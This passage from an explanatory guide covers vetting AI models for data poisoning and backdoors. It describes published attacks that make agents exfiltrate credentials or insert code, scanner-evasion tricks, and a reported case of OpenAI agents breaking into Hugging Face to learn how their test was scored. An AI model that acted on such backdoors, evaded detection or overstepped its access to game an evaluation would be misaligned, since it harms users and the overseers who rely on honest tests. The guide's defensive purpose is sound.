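Anthropic has been fairly open about how hard poisoning is to detect. In a report on sabotage, it expected backdoors from deliberate data poisoning to be "especially difficult to catch", according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*. Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 also lists poisoning the training data of future models as one of eight specific ways a model might cause serious harm. In this case, the insider would be an AI system, so a customer should ask whether the provider's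 rules on approval and logging cover changes made by models as well as by staff.

OpenAI's EU summary for GPT-6 Astra puts the training text at more than 10 trillion tokens and describes it as "curated and filtered for quality and safety". In its safety overview, OpenAI attributes part of the model's better behaviour to changes in the composition of its pretraining data. The company evidently treats the choice of data as a safety measure, but these statements do not describe how it looks for tampering or how much its filters miss, so they would count as a weak answer in the table above. When a system card does not mention poisoning, the customer should ask directly, because the provider may have unpublished controls.

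Providers also make honest mistakes about their own training data, which is a good reason to ask for the underlying records. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 originally stated that the company had trained on only the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a collection of reasoning puzzles. Anthropic then published a correction saying it had trained on the public test puzzles too. The reported scores came from a separate set of puzzles, so the mistake did little harm.

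Cards can also change after a customer has read them. OpenAI (2026) revised the GPT-6 Astra card on September 22 to correct medical test results that came from a faulty set-up, and added material on a new product a week later. The customer should save a dated copy of every document it relies on.

### Government approvals and bans

A government's decision to use or ban a model may have nothing to do with poisoning. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's chatbot over concerns about how the company handled personal data. A ban can also reflect a trade dispute or which country's laws apply to the company. These may be good reasons for a customer in the same position to avoid the product, but they are not evidence about its training data.

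A customer should also find out what an approval tested. If it tested only data storage and access controls, it provides about as much reassurance against poisoning as a SOC 2 report. According to ExecutiveGov, US defence officials will discuss how to protect the commercial models they already use from poisoned data at a conference planned for February 2027.

### The contract

The contract should turn the provider's answers into obligations. It should name the model version and the date until which the provider will keep it available. It should define a change to include compression, hidden instructions and safety filters, since any of these can alter the model's output while the weights stay the same. Sixty days' notice of a change might be reasonable, with both versions available for comparison. The provider will want an exception for urgent security fixes, which is fair if it tells customers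 immediately.

Many contracts require notice only when someone leaks or steals personal data. After a breach like Mercor's, such a clause might not require a provider to tell customers that intruders could have altered training files. The contract should therefore define an incident to include any suspected unauthorised change to training data, training code or weights. If the provider certifies that it knows of no compromised data, the contract should also require it to report any it discovers later.

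To prepare for a dispute, the contract should require the provider to keep its logs and data fingerprints for a fixed period and let an independent expert examine them if the customer has good evidence of poisoning. The customer should compare the provider's liability limit with the worst harm the customer identified at the start. The ban on training with customer data should cover ratings and corrections. The same terms should apply to every other company in the supply chain.

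A small customer usually can't negotiate any of this with a large provider. It can still choose a business account with better published terms, request a dated model version instead of the latest one, and save a copy of the terms in force when it signs up. A reseller with many customers may already have negotiated better terms.

### Review when the model changes

Before the first use, the customer should choose a fixed set of prompts from its own work and save several hundred answers. It can then run the same prompts on each new version and periodically on the current one. Suppose 20 of 400 answers recommended a certain company before the change and 40 do afterwards. Chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 1% of the time. In a sample of only 40 answers, a rise from two to four could easily be chance. A customer that counts 100 features should expect about one false alarm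 at the 1% level, so a large difference is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove an attack.

The NSA advises that an abrupt change in performance is more likely than a gradual one to come from an attack. This is a poor guide for a hosted language model because an ordinary update is also abrupt and a backdoor may cause no visible change.

The customer should also ask what changed in the training data, whether any company in the chain is new, and whether the outside evaluations cover the new version. If the use has changed, for example from drafting emails to sending them, the customer has to start the vetting again from the worst plausible harm, because the model may not be safe enough for the new use.

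### An invented example: Quillmere

The supplier, the hospital and the figures in this example are invented. Quillmere sells a tool that drafts hospital discharge letters. A hospital wants to use it for 400 letters a day, and a doctor will sign each one. The worst plausible harm is a wrong dose that a tired doctor fails to notice.

The supply chain has three companies. A large developer trained the underlying model, Quillmere fine-tuned it through the developer's service, and an agency supplied the clinicians who edited the training letters. The developer publishes an EU summary and a system card but did not answer the hospital's question about tampering. Quillmere answered all the hospital's questions.

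| Subject | Quillmere's evidence | Hospital's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Data sources and filtering | 18,000 letters from six clinics. The filter caught 276 of 300 planted errors | Fair |
| Contractor controls | 40 clinicians, none with more than 4% of the letters. Fingerprints for every batch | Strong |
| Access logs | The hospital picked 20 changes. In two, the author had approved their own work | Weak until Quillmere fixes it |
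| Tests for backdoors | Standard medical benchmarks only | Weak |
| Outside evaluation | A university tested accuracy but did not see the training data | Fair for accuracy, weak for poisoning |
| Incident history | One stolen password. Quillmere compared every file with a backup and found no changes | Strong |
| Version pinning | A dated version, available for 12 months | Strong |
| Notice of changes | 30 days, with both versions available | Strong |
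| Training on customer data | The contract excludes letters but not doctors' corrections | Weak until Quillmere changes it |

The filter caught 92% of the planted errors. At that rate, about 16 of 200 poisoned letters would get through, and ten poisoned examples were enough for the attacks in PoisonForge. The hospital therefore decides not to rely on the filter for anything that could injure a patient.

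The hospital buys the tool on three conditions. The names and doses of medicines must come directly from the hospital's prescribing system, so the model never writes them. Quillmere must require a second person's approval for every change. It must also stop training on doctors' corrections. The hospital turns down an option to send letters without a signature.

Four months later, Quillmere announces a new version, and the hospital runs 400 old cases through both versions. The current version recommends a particular private physiotherapy company in 12 letters and the new one in 31. The hospital stays on the current version and asks for an explanation. Quillmere's records show that the extra recommendations came from a batch of letters from one clinic, which refers all its patients to that company. Quillmere removes the batch and retrains the model, and the number of letters recommending the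 company falls to 14.

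## Using open-weight models and their derivatives

The hospital in the Quillmere example could write its demands into a contract. Someone who downloads an open-weight model usually has no contract with the developer, but can check some things directly because they have the model itself. "Open model" can mean the developer's own weights, a copy that someone else hosts, a derivative, or an open-data model, and each allows different checks.

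### What a user can check

| What the user gets | Who could have added a backdoor | What the user can check | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own weights | The developer, or anyone who got text into its training data | Whether the file matches the developer's hash or signature | What the model learned in training |
| A copy to download from someone else | The same people, and whoever uploaded the copy | Whether the file is identical to the developer's | The same as for the original, if the files match |
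| A copy running on another company's servers | The same people, and the host | Whether its answers match those of the user's own copy | Which file the host is running |
| A derivative | The same people, and everyone who modified the model | Which model it started from, and the added training data if its maker published it | What else the changes did |
| An open-data model | The developer, or anyone who got text into its training data | The training text, the filters and the training recipe | Whether the published data really produced these weights |

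A downloaded copy is the easiest to check. If its hash matches the developer's, the files are identical and the user doesn't have to trust whoever uploaded the copy. But many copies have been compressed or converted to another format, so their hashes don't match. The user then has to either treat the copy as a derivative or convert the developer's original themselves.

When a model runs on someone else's servers, the user can only compare its answers with those of another copy. Small differences may come from compression or different hardware, and identical answers to ordinary prompts do not rule out a backdoor with a rare trigger. Choosing a reputable host helps only against tampering by the host. Kaplan points out in *The Mole in the Model* (2026) that an honest host will faithfully run a model that already has a backdoor.

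Derivatives are the riskiest of the four. Legitimate fine-tuning also changes the weights, so comparing a derivative with the original can show that someone changed the model but not why. According to ProjectDiscovery's *How abliterated models can get you pwned*, the most common reason people download modified weights without checking them is to get an "abliterated" model, one whose maker has removed its ability to refuse requests. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July Hugging Face had more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored". A lack of refusals would normally be a reason to investigate a model, but it can't serve as a warning sign here because it is what the user wanted.

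Users can check an open-data model most thoroughly, but attackers can also study its published pipeline. flyingpenguin's blog post *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* argues that the real test of a model's origin is to retrain it from verified data, which outsiders can do only when both the weights and data are open. Few users could afford to retrain a large model, and two honest runs would still produce different weights.

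### How cheaply one person can plant a backdoor

The best-known early warning about lookalike models was PoisonGPT in 2023. According to Mada in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, its makers altered an open model to state a falsehood, then uploaded it to a public hub, where it looked just like the original. They edited the weights directly, a method that Li and colleagues found much less effective on recent models.

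Later demonstrations mostly used fine-tuning. In February 2025, *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* described a model that added a malicious script to the web pages it wrote. Training it took fewer than 100 examples and 30 minutes on one graphics processor.

In the most detailed of the recent experiments, Mada fine-tuned five open-weight models from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM, with 8 to 117 billion parameters. The models still fixed security bugs correctly, but when the code came from the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), they also inserted a line that printed a harmless message. The file paths and style of kernel code triggered this behaviour, so there was no odd word to search for.

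Most of the training runs used 2,500 examples, of which 802 contained the extra line. The others taught the models when to leave it out, including 787 that showed the same kinds of bug in other C programs and other operating systems. Training took between 14 minutes and a few hours per model and cost about $30 in computing.

In the test, every model added the line to all 613 fixes to kernel code and to none of the 328 other fixes, though the true rate outside the kernel could still be up to about 0.9%. The test was also narrow, because 463 of the kernel prompts used just four files that Mada had kept out of the training data, and every prompt asked for the same kind of task. The bug fixes themselves were always correct, so a reviewer who checked only whether the bug was gone would have approved them.

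The attack worked equally well on all the models, whose original developers were in China, the United States and Canada. A respected developer's name on a derivative therefore does not protect users from whoever modified it.

Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* reports a similar experiment by Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the software security company Semgrep. She first trained a model to change its JavaScript coding conventions even when the user told it not to. She then used ten poisoned examples to make it write code that would let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100. Larger models were easier to compromise. Dir.bg's *Отравянето на отворени AI модели струва под 100 долара*, a Bulgarian news report, quotes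 her saying on social media that she had made a real backdoor.

Ten examples is believable, since ten were enough for many of the attacks in PoisonForge. But Digital Trends says only that the model produced the flawed code "reliably", which is hard to compare with a measured success rate. Mada's results are stronger evidence because he reports the training mixture and the number of tests.

*Poison with Style* shows how a programmer could set off such a backdoor without the attacker's help. The backdoor's trigger is the code's formatting, which many programmers leave to an automatic tool in their editor. The paper reports that the poisoned models wrote vulnerable code 95% of the time and did almost as well as before on normal work. Safety prompts and a protective form of fine-tuning did not stop the attack.

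In all these experiments, the attacker controlled the fine-tuning, so the results show what a hostile uploader could do to a derivative and are less relevant to an honest developer's own release. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) states that there is no public evidence that anyone has deliberately poisoned a widely used open-source model. This is some reassurance about popular releases, but much less about the thousands of little-known derivatives that few people have examined.

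### Data theft through tools

A model only produces text. The danger comes when agent software treats some of that text as an instruction to use a tool, such as one that sends email or opens files. Many agents let users choose the model. For example, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex CLI, can run on local models. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics* (2026) notes that these may come from Hugging Face, a company's internal collection or a colleague.

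Kaplan gave an assistant for pharmaceutical researchers a backdoor of this kind. He used a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and trained an adapter on about 200 examples, which took a few minutes on his desktop computer. Half the examples were ordinary conversations about medicines. In the other half, the user mentioned confidential drug research and the assistant emailed the details to an outsider, then answered the question without mentioning the email. In Kaplan's demonstration, the trained model did the same, using a dummy email tool. He calls the model deliberately weak and gives no success rate for it.

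Researchers at ProjectDiscovery, a security company, planted a backdoor in a larger model, with 7 billion parameters, and ran it through a real agent, Codex CLI. When the trigger phrase appeared, the agent sent login credentials from the user's project to the researchers. *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*, by slabb, reports that the attack cost less than $50 and trained a set of added weights equal to about 0.6% of the model. It also reports that the backdoor worked every time at first, and 77% of the time after the researchers disabled the added weights in the later layers, where it was most concentrated. Disabling the part of a model where a backdoor is most concentrated may therefore leave it working most of the time.

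The trigger can also be something an office worker would normally type. In *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day*, Goldberg backdoored a model with 0.6 billion parameters so that a routine request triggered it to steal credentials. His example is a company that runs models on its own machines for privacy, but running them locally would not have prevented this theft.

*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) studies an attack that continues over a whole conversation. The attacker publishes a model that seems to specialise in one profession. When a question contains certain ordinary terms from that field, the model looks up what the agent has stored about the user and hides the information in what appears to be a web search. The search goes to the attacker's server. The user gets a helpful answer each time, while the server's reply steers the conversation toward details the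 attacker still lacks.

Zhang and Pei trained the models on 2,500 examples for each trigger. They report that the attack worked in three subject areas and on three model architectures. They also note that centrally hosted services which strictly limit an agent's outside connections are less exposed. This advantage comes from the controls around the model, and someone who runs an open model can set up the same restrictions.

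A backdoored open model can also pass malicious instructions to a trusted hosted one. *You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026) describes speech models with backdoors that one person's voice activates. When that person spoke in a simulated bank, the compromised model added a transfer request to the transcript. Agents built on GPT-4o and several Claude models received the transcript as the user's instructions and made the transfer in up to 87.5% of cases. Further fine-tuning on clean speech removed the backdoor. A company that carefully chooses its main model should therefore also check the smaller models that supply text to it.

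### Backdoors that wait for fine-tuning or compression

Some backdoors do nothing in the downloaded model and become active only after the user modifies it. Krčo and colleagues cite 2026 work by Gloaguen and colleagues in which fine-tuning itself is the trigger. An attacker can prepare such a model by repeatedly fine-tuning copies of it on ordinary data, as a customer would, and observing how the weights change. The attacker then adjusts the weights before release so that the bad behaviour appears only after a similar change.

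Compression gives attackers a similar opportunity. To save memory, users often store each weight with fewer digits. If the compression rounds every weight to the nearest tenth, for example, 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3, so many different models compress to the same one. An attacker can start with a harmful compressed model and look for an original that behaves well but rounds to it. The user tests the original, finds nothing wrong, then compresses it and gets the harmful version. Real compression methods are more complicated, and the attacker has to guess which one the user will choose, but a few methods are very common.

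In both cases, the earlier test may have been accurate, but for a different model. A model's behaviour can change after testing even when the attacker did not plan it, as when clean fine-tuning strengthened the backdoor that Hu and colleagues had planted in pretraining. The user therefore has to test the model in the form that will run. That test can still miss a rare trigger, but the bad behaviour at least has a chance to appear.

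A third kind of backdoor lets the publisher of an open model steal a customer's fine-tuning data. Zhang, Sun and colleagues showed this with four popular models of 3 to 32 billion parameters and two datasets. The publisher trains the model so that it can later extract the customer's private examples from the fine-tuned version. It only needs to be able to send prompts to that version, as anyone can with a public chatbot. A test before fine-tuning could not reveal the theft, because the model does not yet contain any private data. A company that fine-tunes on confidential records therefore needs either to trust the publisher of the base model, even if it runs the model itself, or to keep the fine-tuned model away from the public.

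### Getting the right file and keeping it

The first step is to use the developer's own repository, preferably through a link on its official website. Popularity on a download site is a poor guide. In 2026, someone copied the description of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model and published a fake version that reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the fake showed about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes within 18 hours, though the attackers had probably inflated both figures. Users who followed its instructions ran a script that installed a program to steal passwords and other data. Researchers found six more repositories with a similar script, several with names that suggested derivatives of well-known models.

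The user should then pin the exact version. A repository's owner can replace a file without changing its name, so software that always fetches the latest version may later load a different model. Hugging Face gives each version its own identifier, so the user can record the identifier of the version they tested and set their software to request only that one.

Next, the user should compute the file's hash and compare it with the one the developer published. Ideally, the published hash comes from somewhere other than the download page, because an intruder who can replace the file there may be able to replace the hash too. A matching hash shows only that the user's file is the same as the developer's. The user should check the hash again on the machine that runs the model, since Kaplan warns that anyone who can write to that machine can swap the weights or add a malicious adapter. Any adapter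 needs its own hash, because adding one can leave the main file unchanged.

A signature adds evidence about who released the file. The developer signs the file's hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly this file. If the user also knows that the public key belongs to the developer and that nobody has stolen the private one, the signature shows that the developer released the file. The signature does not prove that the training was clean. Kaplan writes that a model's provenance "can only tell you who shipped it, not what it does". A developer may sign poisoned weights without knowing that the training data was poisoned, and a dishonest developer can sign a backdoored model.

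Some model file formats can carry ordinary malware. Older PyTorch model files often use a Python format called pickle, which can run commands as soon as the user opens the file. The newer Safetensors format is safer because it stores only the weights and a description of how to arrange them. But a Safetensors file can still contain weights with a backdoor, and the format would not have protected someone who ran the script in the fake Privacy Filter repository. Some models also need extra code from the repository. The user should read that code before running it, or choose a model that doesn't need it.

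The chat template, which arranges the conversation into the text that the model receives, is another file to read. Someone can add a rule to the template that changes the model's instructions under certain conditions. The weights stay the same, so their hash still matches. Pillar Security's *From discovery to large scale validation* describes such backdoors across 18 models and four programs for running them. Anyone who reads the template can see this kind of backdoor, unlike one in the weights, but few people treat templates as code that could be dangerous.

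The user should record every modification and test the model again after each one. Suppose a company downloads a model, fine-tunes an adapter, merges it into the weights and compresses the result. For each step, it should record who did the work, the data and settings, and the hash of the new file, then rerun the earlier prompts plus some for the new use. If the final model behaves strangely, the company can go back through the saved versions to find where the behaviour first appeared.

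If the developer reports a backdoor in the original model, the company can also use these records to find every adapter and compressed copy that depends on it.

### Hugging Face's position in 2026

Most of this procedure depends on Hugging Face or a similar site to deliver the right files, and events in 2026 gave users reasons not to rely on the site alone. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the July break-in by OpenAI's agents and reported in August that the agents seemed to have broken in mainly to find out how their test was scored. That would have given them little reason to alter models, but it is unclear whether they altered any.

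A user can check a single model without waiting for an answer about the whole site. Someone who recorded a model's hash before July can compare it with the hash of a fresh download, and a match shows that the file has not changed. Someone who downloaded a model during or after the attack can compare it with the developer's own hash, or with a copy that another user saved earlier. A mismatch would not prove an attack, because the developer may have published an update, but it would be a good reason to stop and find out why.

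In September, The Next Web reported that the chip maker Nvidia was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and had promised to keep it open. A richer owner may be able to spend more on security, but Nvidia also publishes its own models, so the company running the main repository would compete with many of the developers who use it. There is no evidence that Nvidia has misused this position, but if developers signed their files with keys they control, users could check them without relying on the repository's owner.

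Hugging Face also decides which models to remove. It disabled the fake Privacy Filter repository. Stokel-Walker reports that it also removed one model whose maker had advertised it for cyberattacks, but that many other models without safety refusals remained in November. A model that is still on the site is not necessarily safe.

### The advantages and costs of open weights

The clearest advantage of open weights is that, unlike a hosted model, the model stays the same until the user changes it. flyingpenguin notes that a hostile fine-tune is a new file with a new hash, so it does not affect a user who has pinned the original. Pinning therefore protects against later tampering, but it does not help if the original already contains a backdoor.

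Another advantage is that users can run the models privately. According to Kaplan, many Western companies run Chinese models on their own machines, or use a Western host, to keep their data off servers they do not trust. That protects the data from the owners of those servers, but an agent with a backdoored model can still send it out. Running the model on a machine with no internet connection can prevent this, though the model could still write insecure code or give slanted advice.

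Open weights also allow more scrutiny. A user can run thousands of tests without asking permission, measure the model's internal activity and share a suspicious file with other researchers. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes work toward a scanner for open-weight models, which an outsider could not run on a hosted model whose weights are secret. Semgrep and flyingpenguin disagree about how useful this access is. Semgrep argues that experts can reverse engineer an ordinary program to learn everything it does, but can barely do this with a model. flyingpenguin replies that every known way of detecting a backdoor needs some kind of access. Both can be right, because open weights make an investigation possible, but finding no backdoor does not show that the model is clean.

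The main drawback of open weights is that nobody can recall a released model, and the developer may not know who has copies. Users therefore have to watch for warnings themselves, and a derivative may have nobody to issue them. Ordinary software has public lists of known flaws and established ways to trace a bad component. Semgrep argues that AI needs similar systems, with independent auditors who can examine a model's data, filters and training.

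The user also has to pay for the security work. Someone must check the files, protect the server, limit what an agent can do, and repeat the tests after every change. A bank may already have people who can do this, but a small clinic may not, and a neglected server could harm the clinic more than a careful provider's mistakes would. Keeping one version for years saves some of this work, but the user also keeps any flaws that the developer has fixed in later versions.

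## Testing a model for hidden backdoors

Someone with a model's weights can run tests that a customer of a hosted model cannot. The table orders the tests by the access they require.

| Access | What a tester can do | Open to a customer of a hosted model? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Guess triggers, question the model about itself, compare answers | Yes |
| Output probabilities | Look for replies that the model is unusually close to giving | Only if the provider returns the probabilities |
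| Internal activations and weights | Measure how the model processes a suspected trigger | No |
| A clean model for comparison as well | Find what later training changed | No |

A customer can ask the provider to run the closed tests, but then has to take the provider's word for the results.

### Prompts and output probabilities

A tester who can only prompt the model has to guess the trigger or get the model to reveal it. Lamerton and Roger's auditors never found a secret loyalty this way without a hint about whom the model favoured.

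Guessing a backdoor's trigger becomes impractical as the trigger gets longer. Testing 24,000 candidate tokens in 150 prompts each takes 3.6 million prompts, which is feasible for a small model. A two-token trigger has 576 million possible pairs, and testing them the same way takes 86 billion prompts. Some triggers have no fixed phrase to guess. Krčo and colleagues cite a backdoor whose trigger is a set of short strings spread across a conversation. *Lethe* (2025), a paper on removing backdoors, describes others that activate only when several triggers appear together, so a tester who tries only one of them sees nothing unusual.

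Output probabilities help because they show which replies a model is close to giving, even when it gives a different one. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) tested an earlier scanner that uses these probabilities to work out the payload. The scanner detected about 77% of the paper's backdoored versions of Llama 3.1 8B. But it assumes that the payload is a fixed text, and it often returned a string other than the payload, so a second model had to judge which results looked suspicious.

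### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that needs the model's files but no clean model for comparison. It relies on language models memorising some of their training text. The backdoored models in their experiments had memorised the poisoned examples especially well.

The scanner first makes the model write out what it has memorised. It supplies the model's chat template up to the point where the user's message begins and lets the model continue. The model often writes a message that closely resembles one from its training. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses each token, to vary the outputs. On average, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the outputs, depending on the model and the backdoor.

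In the second step, the scanner looks for repeated fragments. It groups outputs that share many short runs of characters. In the largest group, it keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of the outputs and joins overlapping runs into longer fragments.

In the third step, the scanner cuts these fragments into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures three things:

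- A is how much the model draws on the candidate when it processes the rest of the prompt. A real trigger tends to have a low value, as if the model handled it separately.
- E is the entropy of the output, which is low when the model is nearly certain of each next token.
- D is the log-probability of the answer that the model would normally give. It is low when the candidate makes that answer unlikely.

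For a backdoor with a fixed reply, the scanner combines them as

score = 0.2 × A + 0.6 × E + 0.2 × D

and keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores. (E also includes small corrections for candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat itself.)

The last step checks whether any of the ten candidate triggers changes the model's behaviour. To detect a backdoor that produces a fixed reply, the scanner puts each candidate in front of 24 unrelated questions and measures how similar the answers become. To detect one that inserts security flaws into code, it checks whether the candidate more than doubles the share of vulnerable programs.

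Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 backdoored models that answered a trigger with a fixed hostile sentence. The models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner detected 36 of them, or 87.8%. In three of the five failures, the ranking step placed a piece of the payload above the trigger. In the other two, the repeated fragments did not contain the trigger. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though it nearly flagged one because a harmless phrase made that model's answers very similar. It also detected five of six models with the harder backdoor, which inserted flaws into code.

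These results cover a narrow range of attacks. All 41 models had the same trigger and payload, and most were trained on about 2,600 examples, half of them poisoned. The study tested only backdoors from fine-tuning, and a model might memorise much less from a few hundred poisoned documents in a pretraining corpus. A tester can search for a trigger without knowing the payload, but the final check and the weights in the score differed between the two payloads. A tester who did not know what payload to expect would need a wider set of checks.

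Scanning is easier because part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger worked about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that other words could also activate the backdoors it studied. But Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train the model not to respond to near matches. A similar trigger usually failed to activate the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted during pretraining, even without such training.

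### What an alarm or a clean scan means

Suppose 2% of the models a company considers have a backdoor of the kind this scanner can find. The 2% is invented, because nobody knows the real figure. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/13), or about 21%, at the 95% confidence level. This is the same formula used for a filter that catches every planted example. The table shows what would happen if the company scanned 10,000 models at that worst-case rate.

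| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 176 | 24 | 200 |
| Clean | 2,058 | 7,742 | 9,800 |

About 8% of the models that set off an alarm have a backdoor (176 of 2,234), compared with about 0.3% of those that pass (24 of 7,766). An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate, and a clean scan lowers the estimated risk from 2% to about 0.3%.

The false-alarm rate strongly affects how likely a backdoor is after an alarm, but has little effect on how likely one is after a clean scan. At a rate of 1%, the chance of a backdoor would be 64% after an alarm and about 0.2% after a clean scan. To support a claim of a 1% rate, the scanner's makers would have to test about 300 clean models without a false alarm.

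The 0.3% also depends on the detection rate, which comes from one trigger and one payload. If the scanner is no more likely to flag models with a certain kind of backdoor than clean models, the scan doesn't change the risk from that kind of backdoor.

### Searching when the tester knows what to fear

A tester may have a particular harm in mind, such as a model that stops refusing dangerous requests. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) examined how much this helps in finding a backdoor. They trained about 800 backdoored models from six base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The backdoors made the models comply with harmful requests, label harmful messages as safe, answer in a negative tone or criticise a particular person. The tester in their study had the model's weights, but neither its training data nor a clean version of it.

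Their simplest method inserts candidate tokens into about 150 prompts, one at a time, and ranks them by how often the harm occurs with each. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. But the researchers had added the real trigger to a pool of about 24,000 random tokens, and inserted every candidate at the position where the model had learned to expect the trigger. The result shows that a trigger often ranks near the top once someone tries it. A tester could try every token in a vocabulary, but there are too many possible phrases to try them all.

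Hughes and colleagues also tried methods that use the model's gradients to build a harmful prompt step by step. These methods never found the trigger and instead produced general jailbreaks, which also work on models without a backdoor.

The simple search can also mistake jailbreaks for triggers. In one backdoored model, a typical random token already made the model comply with 53% of harmful requests, so a high success rate was little evidence that a token was the trigger. In another, the real trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues separated triggers from jailbreaks by measuring how strongly the parameters behind a behaviour such as refusal respond to the input. Real triggers reduced this response far more than most jailbreaks did. A filter based on this measure removed most of the false leads and kept nearly all the triggers. However, they define the cut-off as 0.70 in their method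 but use 0.80 in their results, so the cut-off needs to be tested on new models.

Triggers based on meaning are harder to search for but can be easier to find by accident. One model trained with various phrases for Joe Biden as the trigger also responded to the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama, up to 97% of the time. The backdoor that criticises one person had no special token to find, and Hughes and colleagues call it the hardest to detect in their collection. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known payload to such a trigger. They looked for changes to the model's internal activity that would produce the payload, then interpreted those changes. This worked on simple artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

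A tester who can't find the trigger can still watch for the moment when it takes effect. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites simple classifiers, called probes, that detected imminent misbehaviour from the internal activations of models like those in *Sleeper Agents*. Their AUROC was above 99%, meaning they gave a triggered prompt a higher score than a clean one more than 99% of the time. The probes did not need examples of the trigger, but they may fail on other model families or when an attacker has trained the model to evade them. They also detect a backdoor only when someone triggers it, so they are more useful for monitoring a model in use than for testing it before purchase.

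### Comparing the model with a clean one

A clean model gives the tester a standard for normal behaviour. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, start with a public model that they trust, which may come from a different family. They train it to reproduce the suspect model's internal activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since those prompts almost certainly do not include the trigger, the trusted model learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing but not its backdoor. The tester then gives both models a wider range of prompts and looks for those where they still differ. For a prompt x, the difference is

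difference(x) = sum over layers of (1 − cos θ)

where θ is the angle between the two models' activations in a layer.

Researchers tested 12 models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, eight of them with backdoors, on 518 groups of ten prompts. For every backdoored model, another model rated at least one of the ten groups with the largest differences as related to the backdoor. One backdoor was triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. The group of ordinary prompts about Harry Potter ranked first for that model, even though those prompts did not activate the backdoor. A tester could follow that clue to the real trigger.

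The method is less useful against a trigger made of random characters, because no ordinary prompt comes close to it. Haselhorst and colleagues also added a few groups that they knew were close to the triggers, so a tester with a truly general set of prompts might do worse. The result is a ranking, and a person has to judge whether anything in it is suspicious, because even a clean model has a top ten. Each test also requires a new training run.

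In the same study, Haselhorst and colleagues tested the assumption behind Microsoft's scanner by trying to extract memorised poison from a backdoored model they had trained. They found only weak evidence of memorisation. Their setup differed from Microsoft's in two ways that could explain this. Their backdoors respond to meaning, so there is no fixed phrase to repeat, and only about 5% of their training examples contained the trigger. Activation matching strengthened the evidence of memorisation, so a tester could combine it with extraction.

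Haselhorst and colleagues also simulated an attacker who knows about their method and trains the backdoored model to stay close to the public one. In the mildest version, the Harry Potter group fell from first to ninth or 31st place, depending on the prompts used in this training, and the backdoor worked less than half the time, down from 100%. In the harshest, the group fell as low as 86th and the backdoor worked 13% of the time. They conclude that an attacker can't hide the backdoor without sacrificing it. That seems too strong, because a backdoor that works 48% of the time is still dangerous in an agent, and a tester who reads only the top ten would miss a group in 31st place. They also tried this attack on only one backdoor.

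### Reading what fine-tuning changed

A tester can often download the exact model that a derivative was made from. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared several ways of using that original model, testing them on five backdoors planted in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. Each method compares the two models and ranks the words that fine-tuning made more prominent. If a trigger makes the model talk about whales, a good method ranks "whale" near the top.

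One method compares output probabilities on ordinary text, and another compares activations. A third subtracts the old weights from the new ones, finds the main directions of the change and identifies the words each direction would make more likely. The table shows the best rank, out of 72,558 words, of any word naming the payload. In the "hidden" columns, the attacker has trained the model not to favour those words when the trigger is absent.

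| What the tester compares | Whales | Whales, hidden | Hostile reply | Hostile reply, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities | 1 | 8,582 | 2 | 789 |
| Activations | 131 | 13,983 | 267 | 8,387 |
| Weights | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The first method worked on the ordinary backdoor, even though the model almost never mentioned whales without the trigger, because fine-tuning had made the word slightly more likely everywhere. The attacker could train that trace away. The best weight-based method was much harder to evade in this way, and it put a relevant word in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings.

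An attacker can defeat the weight-based methods with a different trick, reordering the units inside each layer. This makes nearly every weight look different but leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. It doesn't affect the other two methods, which test the model's behaviour. A tester should therefore use both kinds of method, though an attacker could also try both tricks.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. For one version of the backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, the words that seemed to reveal the backdoor were words of refusal. They ranked just as high in the control model, whose fine-tuning had also involved refusals. The study scored each method by the rank of a word the researchers already knew, whereas a real tester would have to notice the word in a list without knowing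 what to look for.

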